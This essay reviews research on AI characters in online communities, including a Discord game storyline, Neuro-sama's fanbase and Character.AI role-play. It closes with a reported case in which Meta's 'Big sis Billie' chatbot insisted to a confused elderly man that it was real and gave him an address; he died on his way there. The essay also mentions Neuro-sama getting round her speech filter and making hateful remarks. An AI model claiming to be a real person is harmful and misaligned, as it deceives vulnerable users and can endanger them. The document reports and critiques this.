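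In the thesis, Sun measured engagement by asking members to rate a single statement, "I want to keep interacting with X", where X was the character. Members were keener to continue with Catherine than with Jerry but did not enjoy her more, which is a little odd. The plot may explain this, because people can want to know what happens next without finding the conversation any better. Another possible reason is that Catherine's event had just finished, whereas Jerry was always available, and people may want more of something that has just ended.

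### What players said about the story

Eight of the fifteen agreed to an interview of about 40 minutes. Many of them felt that Catherine showed emotion and sympathy, and some felt sympathy for her in return. One player felt sorry for her because of the malicious people in her past and admired her for trying to help others. Another wrote himself into the plot by inventing a backstory as an orphan whom Domain had modified. This gave him something to talk about with Catherine, who comforted him when he told her the story.

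Catherine's ties to other characters also mattered. One player tried to threaten her by claiming that he had kidnapped David. Worried about David, she eventually revealed where she was. Another player contrasted her with Jerry, who had no family to talk about and seemed "more like a loner". A one-sentence prompt could give Jerry a brother, but members of the DE server had already met David and many had voted on his fate, so they had their own reasons to care when Catherine mentioned him.

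Players also wanted to follow the plot. One compared it to reading a book or playing a role-playing game, and was excited to uncover the story alongside the characters. Another noticed that Catherine talked like a robot at first and became more human as the days passed, while Jerry never changed. Sun attributes the change in Catherine to her prompt, which left out her personal struggles during the warm-up, so her replies were neutral and informative. Later instalments added those struggles, and her replies began to reflect them.

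Members also followed each other's exchanges with Catherine, and the ongoing story gave them something to discuss. One interviewee, a moderator on the server, felt he should help her because she was new and would be there for only a few days. Another interviewee found talking to her "more meaningful and productive than general chats with other players", which suggests that conversations with Catherine may have replaced some conversations between members.

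The players did not agree that more control over the story made a character better. Two of them preferred talking to David, who had no prepared answers. One remembered Catherine repeatedly saying that a question was a "blind spot" for her, and could not recall David doing anything similar.

### Does the story deserve the credit?

Sun and colleagues conclude that storytelling "significantly enhances" the engagement and believability of chatbots in communities. The message counts are good evidence that the events attracted people, and the interviews show that the plot was one reason. It is much harder to tell how much of the effect came from the story.

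Comparing Catherine with Jerry did not isolate storytelling as the variable, though Sun argues in the thesis that it did. Catherine also had pictures, prepared answers, a richer persona, daily votes, a short run and an organised event around her. Any of these could have made members want to keep talking to her. A fairer test would put the same Catherine on several similar servers and randomly assign each one either the plot or only the chat. A third version, with the plot but no vote, would show whether voting adds anything.

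Jerry came first and Catherine second for everybody. Sun and colleagues think this order affected the scores for ease of use, and it could have affected other scores too. Members had also had about ten months to get used to Jerry, while Catherine was new. The drop in activity during David's event suggests that novelty wears off within days.

Neither the conference paper nor the thesis reports a test of statistical significance, which would estimate how easily chance alone could produce differences this large. "Significantly" therefore has only its everyday meaning here. With 15 respondents, a few people in an unusual mood could shift an average noticeably.

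The choice of respondents also favours Catherine. The team recruited core members who had followed both events, which excluded anyone who found David's story dull and left. People who had never cared for chatbots were also unlikely to qualify. The sample was mostly male, like the server, where men outnumbered women by about eight to one. Unlike players of an ordinary game, some members of a blockchain game may also have a financial interest in the project's success, which gives them another reason to attend its events.

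Three of the nine authors worked for the company rct.ai. The game's developers supported the project, and the events also promoted DE's characters and world. These ties don't invalidate the findings, but independent researchers need to confirm them.

### More natural, but no more engaging

Catherine had both a persona and a plot, so the study of her cannot separate their effects. *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested personas without a plot, using a chatroom of ten AI fans that reacted to a four-minute recording of the South Korean girl group LOONA.

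In one version, each of the ten fans had a persona. Minji, from Busan, was usually silent until her favourite singer, Gowon, appeared. Terry, from Singapore, knew the group's history and couldn't resist explaining it to newcomers. In the other, the fans had only first names and a shared instruction to behave like a LOONA fan watching in a live chat. Every eight seconds, the language model determined whether each fan posted and what they wrote.

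The personas made a large difference to the chat. Without them, all ten fans posted at almost every opportunity, about 32 times each. In one session they all copied "orbits assemble" (Orbits are LOONA's fans) from an example in the prompt and posted it at the same moment. With personas, Minji posted about nine times and the most talkative fans about 32. The instructions did not always work, though. Maya, a newcomer instructed in her persona to type rarely, posted almost as often as anyone.

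Eleven human K-pop fans watched the video with both versions of the chat, in random order. They rated the audience with personas as more natural (5.45 out of 7, against 4.00 without). If personas made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The two versions did not differ significantly in how connected participants felt to the audience (3.64 with personas, 3.09 without), in how engaged they were (3.95 and 3.86) or in their emotional response.

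These results are tentative. Eleven people are too few to reveal a modest effect, so personas may help people feel connected after all. The finding on naturalness is also uncertain, because it was the only one of ten comparisons with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If personas had no effect on any of ten independent measures, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one such result. Kim and colleagues also used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although the same people rated both audiences.

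The interviews help explain the result. Eight of the eleven participants could not clearly pick out individual fans and paid attention to the general mood of the chat. Six felt as if they were watching with other people, several of them even when the fans had no personas. None of the participants was a LOONA fan, and some did not know what to say about a group whose members they could not tell apart.

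The DE players, by contrast, already knew the game, and Catherine was a single character with the whole channel's attention, whereas Minji was one voice among ten. The K-pop chat had no live story or votes, so it does not contradict Sun and colleagues' claim about storytelling. But it is a reason not to assume that people will engage more with a character simply because it seems more lifelike. Shared knowledge of a fictional world, or affection for it, may matter more than the quality of the persona.

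### Hyborg Agency

Sun later built a second set of Discord characters in a project called Hyborg Agency. Three mechanical deer, descended from a Nokia phone, a Macintosh computer and a Sony Walkman, live in an online forest. Visitors can walk up to them in the forest or write to them in a Discord channel, where messages from the forest also appear. The deer run on GPT-4 and mix ordinary English with fragments of computer code. Their prompts have room for 50 rounds of conversation, ten times as many as Catherine's. Sun gave them backstories but kept their personalities fairly neutral, and the project had no live story to vote on.

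Fourteen experts (twelve in some passages of the thesis) in fields such as AI, game studies and media art tried the system in pairs. They spent 20 to 30 minutes in the forest and then 15 to 20 minutes on Discord, and rated both on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | Forest | Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 5.79 | 5.43 |
| Wish to keep interacting | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Emotions | 4.57 | 4.71 |
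| Personality | 5.29 | 5.07 |
| Motivation | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 4.36 | 5.21 |

Sun acknowledges that the group was too small for significance tests and treats the scores as indications, but still reads too much into some of them. Sun suggests that the deer seemed more emotional and more motivated on Discord because people could watch each other's conversations there. On each of these measures, Discord led by two points in total across fourteen people, so one person changing an answer from 4 to 6 could account for the whole lead. Sun also writes that the forest scored higher on engagement, but the averages for wanting to continue are identical. Everyone visited the forest first, so they may have been tired by the time they reached Discord.

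The experts' comments are more useful than their scores. One compared the deer's constant questions to sitting at an awkward dinner table. Another tried to start an argument and lost interest when the deer wouldn't argue back. A game researcher wanted the characters' lives to carry on without him. He said it would feel more real if a deer talked to other people at night and told him the gossip in the morning. Catherine's daily instalments partly met this wish, because something new happened to her every day.

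A character that remembers a whole community can also pass on what people tell it. One expert mentioned to a deer that she loved tofu skin, then realised she would have to be careful what she said. Another worried that someone could inspect the logs of every conversation. The researcher who had wanted to hear the night's gossip also feared the deer might pass information about him to people he didn't want to talk to, and suggested a blacklist.

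## How an audience bonds with an AI streamer

Catherine's story lasted four days, too short to show how people feel about an AI character they have followed for years. The best-studied case of a longer bond is Neuro-sama, an AI VTuber that has streamed on Twitch since December 2022.

### Neuro-sama

Most VTubers are human performers, known by the Japanese word *nakanohito* ("the person inside"), who talk to the audience while software makes an animated avatar copy their expressions and movements. Neuro-sama's words come from a language model instead. A text-to-speech program reads them out in a high-pitched voice, and captions appear beside her avatar, an anime-style girl. Her developer, a British programmer known as Vedal, has declined to explain how the language model works.

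In 2018, Vedal's first version of Neuro-sama could only play osu!, a rhythm game. The current version chats with viewers, sings, plays games and talks to guests, many of them human VTubers. In March 2023, Vedal introduced her twin sister, Evil Neuro, a second AI character who is more menacing and melancholy. Vedal appears as a green turtle, often sitting on one twin's head while he works on their code. Fans call themselves the Swarm, after a storyline about taking over the world with drones.

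Neuro-sama is now one of the most popular streamers on Twitch, human or AI. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) reports that it had 165,268 paying subscribers when it was the platform's most popular channel. Subscriptions peaked at 343,215 in January 2026, and as of October only two channels had ever had more. Viewers can buy subscriptions as gifts for each other, so fewer people paid than these totals suggest. The channel also has about a million followers on Twitch, where following is free, and 1.1 million on the Chinese platform Bilibili.

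### Who the fans in the study were

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans, interviewed 12, and analysed chat logs from her channel and those of two human VTubers.

More than half of the survey respondents watched Neuro-sama's streams or clips almost every day, and 77% did so at least three times a week. The researchers recruited them through fan groups on Discord and the Chinese messaging service QQ, public social media and personal contacts. They offered three Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes in a draw because these would mainly appeal to people who already knew her. This probably kept out people who fill in surveys for money, but it gave casual viewers little reason to answer. The survey also missed anyone who had watched a few streams and lost interest. Its percentages therefore describe devoted fans and are a poor guide to her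 audience as a whole.

The interviewees were ten men and two women aged 18 to 28, nine of them students. Most had also watched human VTubers, while about half of the survey respondents had not watched them regularly before finding Neuro-sama.

The researchers compared Neuro-sama's logs with those of Filian and Camila, two human VTubers who also stream in English on Twitch, have female avatars and are similarly lively. They chose broadcasts that were mainly conversation and left out special events. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their counts.

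| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Hours | 20.62 | 23.32 | 23.46 |
| Chat messages | 550,628 | 328,645 | 201,511 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Paid messages per 1,000 chat messages | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer. However, her chat was much busier, and Camila's viewers paid for messages almost as often relative to chat size. Camila has recorded songs with Neuro-sama and appears on her streams, so the two channels probably share some viewers.

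### From a funny clip to the Swarm

Almost all respondents (96%) had discovered Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations. They could name more than one source, but only 17% mentioned friends and 7% mentioned forums. So a typical fan's first impression probably came from a short clip of a good moment.

Ye and colleagues asked viewers what had drawn them to the AI streamer. For 92%, the fun of watching the community and the AI interact was important, and for 90%, the unpredictable atmosphere was. Interviewees remembered her fending off risqué jokes from the chat, getting round her own speech filter and controlling a robotic body. One said the entertainment came from viewers asking questions that drew out interesting answers. Another enjoyed how she jumped between subjects, which made her knowledge seem both vast and disorganised.

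The survey then asked whether a specific moment had turned respondents from casual into regular viewers. Respondents mentioned special events and streams in 19% of cases. The main example is Evil Neuro's birthday stream, where many viewers felt that she had received less than her sister. They were annoyed on her behalf, and one respondent became "a firm member of the swarm" from then on. Ye and colleagues explain this with social identity theory, which describes how people come to define themselves as members of a group. According to the theory, a shared conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive, and here viewers who had been watching separately now had someone to defend.

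The researchers call such events the crucial catalyst for lasting loyalty, but the 19% of respondents who mentioned them are too few to support that claim. Just as many mentioned conversations about the AI's mind and existence, such as those in which Neuro-sama argued with Vedal that her emotions were real. The researchers also asked people to look back for a single moment, which may have led some to name a turning point they never had, since many fans probably just kept watching.

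In the last stage of the path, a stable persona keeps fans attached. One interviewee felt that "the core Neuro-sama is still there", while another said that many small upgrades to her intelligence, voice and personality had made her growth obvious. These comments suggest that fans can enjoy changes in a character as long as they still recognise her. They don't establish that stability keeps people watching, because the survey missed anyone who left when she changed. Researchers would need to follow new viewers for months to find out whether most of them go through these stages.

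### A friend, a daughter and a technical project

Ye and colleagues also gave the fans twelve statements about how they thought, felt and behaved towards Neuro-sama.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I like her as a streamer | 99% |
| Her streams make me feel relaxed and comfortable | 98% |
| I feel happy when she is praised for doing well | 94% |
| She has a coherent and unique "personality" | 83% |
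| I wonder what she would say about an interesting topic | 79% |
| I pay close attention to how she behaves and responds | 76% |
| I often want to ask her something or give my opinion | 69% |
| I often think about why she says certain things | 56% |

The paper reports the second result as fans finding comfort in the streams, which sounds stronger than the statement the fans agreed with. Many people also feel relaxed and comfortable watching a favourite sitcom. The survey had no questions about whether fans turned to Neuro-sama when they were upset or suffered when she was offline, so its results can't show whether the bond is attachment in the psychological sense.

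The survey's statements come from a questionnaire on parasocial interaction, but people wonder what the streamer would say about something between encounters with her, which suggests a parasocial relationship. The survey mixes the two concepts, as Schramm and colleagues found that many earlier studies did.

In another question, fans could tick as many descriptions of their relationship with her as they thought fitted. Of these fans, 72% chose "a tech project created by a talented developer", 70% a virtual friend, and 69% a digital daughter (the community's phrase is "electronic daughter"). Only 45% chose a program to be tested and explored. Since 72% and 69% add up to 141%, at least 41% must have ticked both the project and the daughter, so many fans evidently see no conflict between the two.

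The researchers conclude that more than half of the fans reject the idea that their relationship is a test of a program. That conclusion is too strong, because not ticking "program to be tested" is different from rejecting it. A fan who left it unticked may find the description slightly off, or may have ticked three other boxes and moved on.

Some interviewees responded to Neuro-sama as they would to a person, partly because she seems childlike. Another compared their feelings for her to liking something from anime, comics or games. Both kinds of fan knew she is artificial and still cared about her.

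### Consistency in place of humanness

The audience of a human VTuber follows both the performer and the character. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2025), in *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*, interviewed 21 regular viewers and found that much of the intimacy and authenticity they felt came from the performer, while the character offered escapism and novelty. This makes the bond vulnerable, because a performer can slip out of character, fall ill or quit, and fans may not accept a replacement. Kizuna AI, the first VTuber, had a human performer despite her name. Wei, He and Tyson (2025), in *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*, attribute her end largely to having several performers play her.

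Neuro-sama has no human performer who could slip out of character. One fan interviewed by Ye and colleagues described her as "a complete role-play that never breaks character". From comments like this, the researchers argue that consistency has replaced humanness as the mark of authenticity. Fans of a human VTuber may ask how much of the real person they are seeing, whereas Neuro-sama's fans, on this account, find her authentic if she keeps behaving like Neuro-sama.

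The idea helps explain how fans can value both her unpredictability and her consistency. They can't guess her next sentence, but when they hear it they recognise it as the sort of thing she would say.

There is little direct evidence for this argument, though. The survey had no question about whether Neuro-sama seemed authentic, or why. In it, 83% of respondents saw a coherent personality, but people can see one in a cartoon character without thinking about authenticity. The argument therefore rests on twelve interviews, and the researchers list "not important" among the answers about her lack of a performer.

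An AI streamer's persona can also change, though Ye and colleagues write as if the technology guaranteed a stable one. Language models can drift out of character during a long conversation, and Vedal keeps changing the system. Wei and colleagues found many fan posts about changes in the twins' personas. One fan asked why Neuro had "become more evil than Evil lately", and after Neuro-sama got a new avatar, another thought she always seemed to be frowning.

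The twins still depend on one person, Vedal, who decides what they do, maintains their personas and befriends the streamers who appear with them. Wei and colleagues found that viewers worry about his judgement and wellbeing much as other fans worry about a performer's. Many think of him as the twins' father, and one wrote, "I honestly wouldn't watch anymore if Neuro is taken over by someone else." That viewer would presumably leave even if the new owner kept the persona unchanged.

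Audiences can also object when an AI takes over from a person. In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced his "last stream as a human being" and declared himself the world's first AI streamer, with an AI version of himself that would stream endlessly. Readers on X added a note that Neuro-sama had been active since 2022. Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*, reports that viewers called him a sellout and that he then said the stream was not AI after all. His fans had got to know a person, whereas Neuro-sama's fans had known she was an AI since her debut as a VTuber. This is only one muddled episode, but it fits the view that an AI streamer's audience cares about consistency, and it suggests that this includes consistency with what viewers believed about the streamer when they started watching.

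### How viewers repair the persona

Wei and colleagues studied what viewers wrote without being prompted by researchers. They collected roughly 108,000 Reddit posts and comments about Neuro-sama and 136,083 comments from her YouTube channel, dating from January 2023 to May 2025. A language model picked out the posts relevant to each research question, and its selections matched the researchers' judgments about 96% of the time on samples they checked by hand. Another program grouped the posts by topic. The researchers then read up to 100 typical posts from each topic and sorted the topics into categories.

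The study's percentages are based on posts, not people, so someone who posts every day has far more influence on the results than someone who posts once a year. Most of the material came from Neuro-sama's own YouTube channel and fan forum, so the study has the same bias towards enthusiasts as the survey, but viewers chose the subjects they discussed.

Viewers turned many of Neuro-sama's technical faults into character traits. When she ignored Vedal's instructions, they called it teenage rebellion. When one of the twins repeated words, some saw an unloved child seeking attention. A wrong sum, 10 + 9 = 21, became a running joke and was supposedly proof that a clip was genuine. These faults would be a problem in an office assistant, and some of Catherine's players complained about similar ones. Those players needed reliable information to follow a plot, while Neuro-sama's viewers mostly want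 to be amused.

Wei and colleagues found that viewers were similarly relaxed about her insults. They enjoyed them and thought it silly to take offence at an AI, because its words did not express anyone's real opinion. Twitch was less tolerant, and in January 2023 it banned the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct". It gave Vedal no specific reason, but most observers linked the ban to remarks that included Holocaust denial. Vedal then strengthened her speech filters.

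Viewers also invent traits that have no basis in the AI's behaviour. Evil Neuro streams less often than her sister, so fans decided she was the unloved child, then used that idea to explain why she is evil. Wei and colleagues call this a viewer-shaped persona. Such ideas appeared in 31% of the Reddit posts about the twins' personas and 16% of the YouTube comments. Vedal has sometimes made popular fan ideas official. Evil Neuro began as a variant of Neuro-sama and later became her twin.

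Catherine's writers had done something similar with Gustav Weiz, but a small team decided what became canon. In Neuro-sama's community, an idea can become an accepted part of a character simply because thousands of people repeat it. If viewers can explain away each contradiction as a mood or a stage of growing up, the character will seem coherent even when the model's output is not. The birthday stream probably upset people so much because many of them already saw Evil Neuro as the neglected sister.

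Some of the consistency comes from the system. Viewers liked it when the twins brought up jokes or events from earlier streams, and remarks about this made up 4% of the Reddit posts about their personas and 12% of the YouTube comments. These shares are smaller than those for fan-made traits.

The people around Neuro-sama are also important to her appeal. When viewers wrote about what made her appealing, they most often mentioned her relationships with humans (18% of relevant posts on Reddit and 23% on YouTube), ahead of her randomness or cuteness. Another 8% or so on each site were about her relationship with Evil Neuro, which suggests that a relationship with another AI can give an AI character some of the same appeal. In about 70% of the posts with an opinion on whether AI could soon replace VTubers' performers, the writer thought it could not. Many of these writers said that Vedal, the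 guests and the fans created the entertainment, and some found Neuro-sama's output dull or nonsensical on its own.

These are the opinions of people who chose to post about her, and Wei and colleagues did not run an experiment that removed the humans. But their data make it hard to attribute the bond to the AI's persona alone. A developer who copied Neuro-sama's persona and software would still lack her father, sister, friends and four years of shared jokes.

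### Paying to steer the stream

On Twitch, viewers can attach Bits, a currency they buy from the platform, to a chat message. The site highlights the message, so the streamer is more likely to see it. Ye and colleagues call these messages SuperChats, YouTube's name for a similar feature.

They sorted the paid messages into two types. In a proactive message, the viewer tries to take the stream somewhere new with a question, suggestion or command. For example, "What do you remember about me?" led Neuro-sama to start asking viewers for their birthdays. In a reactive message, the viewer comments on what the streamer has already said or done, as when one wished Filian luck in a tournament she was nervous about.

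Proactive messages made up 85% of the paid messages sent to Neuro-sama, while more than half of those sent to the two human streamers were reactive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, classified each message using a minute of video around it. One of the researchers checked 50 messages and agreed with every label, though the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Errors at that rate could not explain so large a difference.

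Ye and colleagues conclude that viewers of a human streamer pay for attention and recognition, while Neuro-sama's viewers pay for a chance to influence what the AI says next. Kommers and Holtzman likewise describe viewers paying to influence which activities she takes up. The DE players voted for free, and each vote counted equally. On Neuro-sama's channel, people who can afford Bits have a better chance of being noticed, and the researchers recommend that AI streamers keep answering free messages.

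The logs record what viewers were trying to do, but the paper does not report how often Neuro-sama followed their lead, or whether a paid question changed the stream more than a free one. Free messages also differed between the channels. Questions and commands were the largest category in Neuro-sama's ordinary chat, at 26%, while general reactions dominated on the human channels. People apparently ask an AI more questions whether or not they are paying, so payment itself is less likely to explain the difference. They may do this because questions are the easiest way to get something funny out of a language model.

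The fans' own reasons for paying fit the researchers' conclusion poorly. Of the respondents, 42% had paid at some point. Asked for their one or two most important motives, 81% of these payers chose affection and support for Neuro-sama, and 77% chose support for Vedal. The other options included influencing the stream's content and testing how the AI would respond. At least 58% of payers must have used their two choices on the two most popular motives (81 + 77 − 100), so at most 42% can have chosen any other motive, including influence.

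Part of the mismatch comes from the survey question, which covered subscriptions as well as paid messages. Somebody who subscribes out of affection may still send an occasional paid message to make the streamer do something silly. A single message can also have both motives. A fan who pays to ask what she remembers about them is steering the conversation, but is also asking for recognition, much like a fan of a human streamer.

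Fans use paid messages to steer Neuro-sama more often than they do with the two human streamers, and most of those who pay say they do it because they like her and want to support her developer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge both motives in their findings, but their abstract presents financial support as a way to participate and not as a reward for performance, a broader claim than the evidence supports.

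### How steady is the income?

The researchers also claim that this kind of payment is more efficient and more stable. They measured efficiency with the payment conversion rate:

payment conversion rate = people who sent a paid message / people who sent any chat message

Of every 10,000 people who wrote in Neuro-sama's chat, 159 paid for a message, a rate of 1.59%. Each person counts once, however many messages they send. The two human streamers had rates of 1.18% and 0.83%. Her rate is clearly higher, but two human channels are too few to show whether this is true of AI streamers in general.

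Among Neuro-sama's paying viewers, non-subscribers spent an average of $16.04 on paid messages and subscribers spent $13.89. Ye and colleagues suggest that subscriptions to an AI's channel may mean less to fans than direct interaction. A simpler explanation is that subscribers already pay every month and have less left to spend on messages.

To measure stability, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to inequality between people's incomes. Here it describes how unevenly a channel's income from paid messages is spread over its streams. With n streams in order from the lowest income to the highest, and x<sub>i</sub> as the income of stream number i, the formula is

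G = Σ (2i − n − 1) x<sub>i</sub> / (n Σ x<sub>i</sub>)

The result is 0 if every stream earns the same and approaches 1 if a single stream out of many earns everything.

If a channel has four streams that earn $100, $200, $300 and $400, the multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is −300 − 200 + 300 + 1,200 = 1,000 and the denominator is 4 × 1,000 = 4,000, which gives a coefficient of 0.25. If the same $1,000 were split into $100, $100, $200 and $600, the coefficient would be 0.40. The difference between these two examples is about as large as the difference between Neuro-sama's coefficient of 0.24 and the human streamers' 0.35 and 0.41.

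With only six or eight streams per channel, one stream with unusually high earnings can determine the coefficient. If seven streams earn $100 each and an eighth earns $400, the coefficient is 0.24, the same as Neuro-sama's. Without the eighth stream, it would be 0. The human streamers' higher coefficients could also reflect one or two streams with unusually high earnings.

The choice of streams is a bigger problem for the claim about stability, because the researchers deliberately left special events out of the logs. Of the fans who had paid, 68% said they did so mainly on special occasions, such as birthdays and collaborations. During one such event, a marathon broadcast on 1 January 2025, the channel received 84,904 gifted subscriptions and 1,201,225 Bits, according to Wei and colleagues. Neuro-sama's income may be steady from one ordinary stream to the next and still depend heavily on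 a few big days a year.

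## Why people treat a character as real

A fan who calls Neuro-sama a daughter may believe that she has feelings, or may be playing along with a story in which Vedal is her father. Other fans may just be responding to a childlike voice out of habit, without having thought about what produces it. Their messages all look much the same in a chat log.

### Belief, make-believe and habit

Some people who believe a character is real think that a human is typing its replies. Others know that software writes the replies but think that the software has feelings. Anyone with access to the system can check whether a human is typing, but there is no agreed test for feelings in a machine.

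The best evidence that people believe a character is real is how they act when they would lose something by being wrong. Someone who packs a suitcase to visit a character believes the character exists. Their statements are weaker evidence, especially in a channel where everyone is playing along.

People who are playing along can step out of the fiction when they want to. They can discuss and criticize the character as a piece of writing and make everyday plans without consulting it.

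Habit is the most likely explanation when people start treating a machine socially within minutes, have no story to play along with, and say they have no reason to treat it that way.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it.

### Manners towards machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, as if to spare its feelings, even though they were experienced users who denied that computers have feelings. This line of research is known as "computers as social actors". *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes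 its explanation as the "mindless" use of social rules such as politeness. Speech or turn-taking is enough to trigger these rules, and people follow them before considering whether they make sense.

Some people seem to be polite to an AI even when it takes them extra time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 adults in the UK chatted privately with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or skip this and finish sooner, and 44% said goodbye.

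In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation, and their odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which works out at roughly 28% of people. Habit could therefore explain a good part of the behaviour, but something else seems to build up over the weeks, since politeness alone should have had its full effect in one conversation. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

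### Playing along

In *Roleplay with chatbots on character.ai*, Ask and Sihvonen (2025) studied Character.AI from 2022 to 2024, focusing on chatbots of Simon "Ghost" Riley, a soldier from the *Call of Duty* games. They argue that the platform is best understood as an open-world, text-based role-playing game with storylines written by its users. It has no official rules and no way to win, but players borrow conventions from fan fiction and romance, such as a greeting in which the player and the character reach an inn with only one bed.

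The fans in this study already cared about Ghost before they talked to a chatbot version of him. Their affection came from the game and other fans, so it is not evidence that they believed anything about the chatbot.

In *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape*, Tomlinson (2026) found a similar attitude in online forums. One user called Character.AI "interactive Wattpad", comparing it to a site where people publish fan fiction. Another felt comfortable talking to the characters because bots would not judge what anyone wrote, which assumes that nobody is there to judge. But users of a similar app, Talkie, did much the same things without describing them as fan fiction, and Tomlinson could not explain why. Two people can therefore both behave like role-players but understand what they are doing quite differently.

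*Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) draws on several literary scholars who have tried to describe the state of mind of people who treat a character as real. Wilde distinguishes the "Eliza effect", in which people have feelings for a technology that they usually reserve for humans, from the "character effect", in which they build up a fictional person through make-believe. Bernini thinks that chatbot users "simultaneously know and partially forget" that no other human is involved.

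Bell then read popular posts in Reddit's Character.AI forum between June and August 2024. One user complained that a "pure evil character" would develop a conscience as soon as the user mentioned being sad, and that calm characters became furious over a harmless joke. Others described the bot as an actor who had forgotten which part it was playing. Bell concludes from this language that users see the chatbot as having a humanlike mind and will, and hold it responsible for its performance.

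Using verbs such as "thinks" for a character is weak evidence that people believe it has a mind. People also say that their phone "thinks" they are in another city, and they don't suppose that it has opinions. Complaints that a character is performed poorly are better evidence of make-believe, because the people who make them know that they are watching a performance.

### The edge of the game

Game scholars use the term "magic circle" for the space in which the rules of a game replace those of ordinary life. When a DE player told Catherine that he had kidnapped David, the kidnapping was part of a story, so nobody needed to call the police. Players can treat such claims as fiction as long as they know when they are in the game.

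AI characters often appear in places where people don't expect fiction. Catherine appeared on Discord, where members also talk to their friends. In the thesis, Sun argues that such characters create meaningful interactions by crossing the boundary between the fictional and the real openly and for a purpose. Catherine's fictional origin was clear, since every instalment was set in Skuld City in 2045.

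Telling a character from a person can be harder in a private chat. Bell found users who suspected that a human was typing the character's replies. One was deep in a role-play when the character suddenly wrote "wait what", and decided that a real person must have been reading along. Another was so unsettled that they sent the same text to the same character from several phones, and concluded from the results that it was not a person. The suspicion was common enough that Character.AI addressed it in its FAQ.

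Character.AI used to display the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" under every chat. Users could read this and still believe a human was writing the replies, because a person playing a part also makes things up. The company later changed the notice to state that the user is talking to a chatbot and not a real person.

Bell did not count these posts, so they don't show how common the suspicion is. Some users checked their suspicion by asking the forum, where other members told them, with some exasperation, that it was a bot. Because the chats were private, users got this correction only after going elsewhere to ask for it. In a Discord channel, other members could have corrected them on the spot.

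### Why a refusal seems lifelike

Players described Catherine as cautious, and some said she tended to "get annoyed or angry". Three of the eight people Sun and colleagues interviewed said her reluctance and resistance made her seem more realistic and autonomous. In the paper's example, she turned down a player's request for a date. Generalising from this and other projects in a thesis, Sun concludes that believability comes from perceived autonomy, including the capacity to disobey, and not merely from consistency or friendliness.

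A character may seem more real when she sometimes refuses a request. A plausible reason is that the user's own request is enough to explain a reply that goes along with it, but not a refusal, so the user imagines motives for her, although a language model produced the refusal.

A simpler explanation is that people expect chatbots to comply, so any refusal is surprising and therefore memorable. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that disobedience can make users curious. If surprise is the whole explanation, random refusals would work as well as ones that suit the character, and the effect would fade once players came to expect refusals.

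Complaints on Reddit suggest that surprise doesn't fully explain why people treat a character as real. One user described a calm character who flew into a rage over a joke and found it "just not believable". The same user was also tired of characters that merely mimicked them, and the expert lost interest in Sun's mechanical deer because it would not argue back. Resistance seems to help when it follows from who the character is. The "wait what" episode is consistent with this, since the out-of-character line made the user believe in a human behind the character, not in the character itself.

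This is still weak evidence for a general rule, because the support from Catherine's event comes from three players' comments and the study did not vary how often she refused. A proper test would compare three versions of her: one that always complies, one that refuses for reasons in her story, and one that refuses equally often but at random. If the last two seemed equally lifelike, surprise would be the better explanation.

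A character's resistance can also put people off. *CompanionSim* (2026), which used synthetic conversations to study companion chatbots, found that people liked and trusted a chatbot less when it invalidated the user. Catherine could avoid this by turning down a date without belittling the player who asked.

### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, a chatbot convinced Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, that it was a woman waiting for him in New York. He had never fully recovered from a stroke and had begun having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. The chatbot, which talked to him privately on Facebook Messenger, was Big sis Billie, a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is a Reuters investigation of the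 case, based on the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

Their conversations totaled about a thousand words. They began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by accident, and the chatbot flirted with him from then on. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked it. It said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love", and he suggested that they wait and see. When it proposed a meeting, he offered to visit instead, then repeatedly asked whether it was real. "I'm REAL," it replied, and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

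On the evening of 25 March, he set off for the train with a suitcase, although his family had spent the day trying to stop him. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

Wongbandue clearly believed that somebody was waiting for him, but it is much less clear that he ever saw their chats as make-believe. Horwitz reports that he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play. Billie's opening line introduces her as "your older sister and confidante". Anyone who knows she is an AI character would read that as an invitation to make-believe, but he may not have.

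When he asked whether she was real, he meant outside the story, but the program answered in character. An actor on stage would drop the part if a frightened spectator asked whether the gun was loaded. Meta had not required its chatbots to drop theirs. Its internal rules, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under her name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to her picture.

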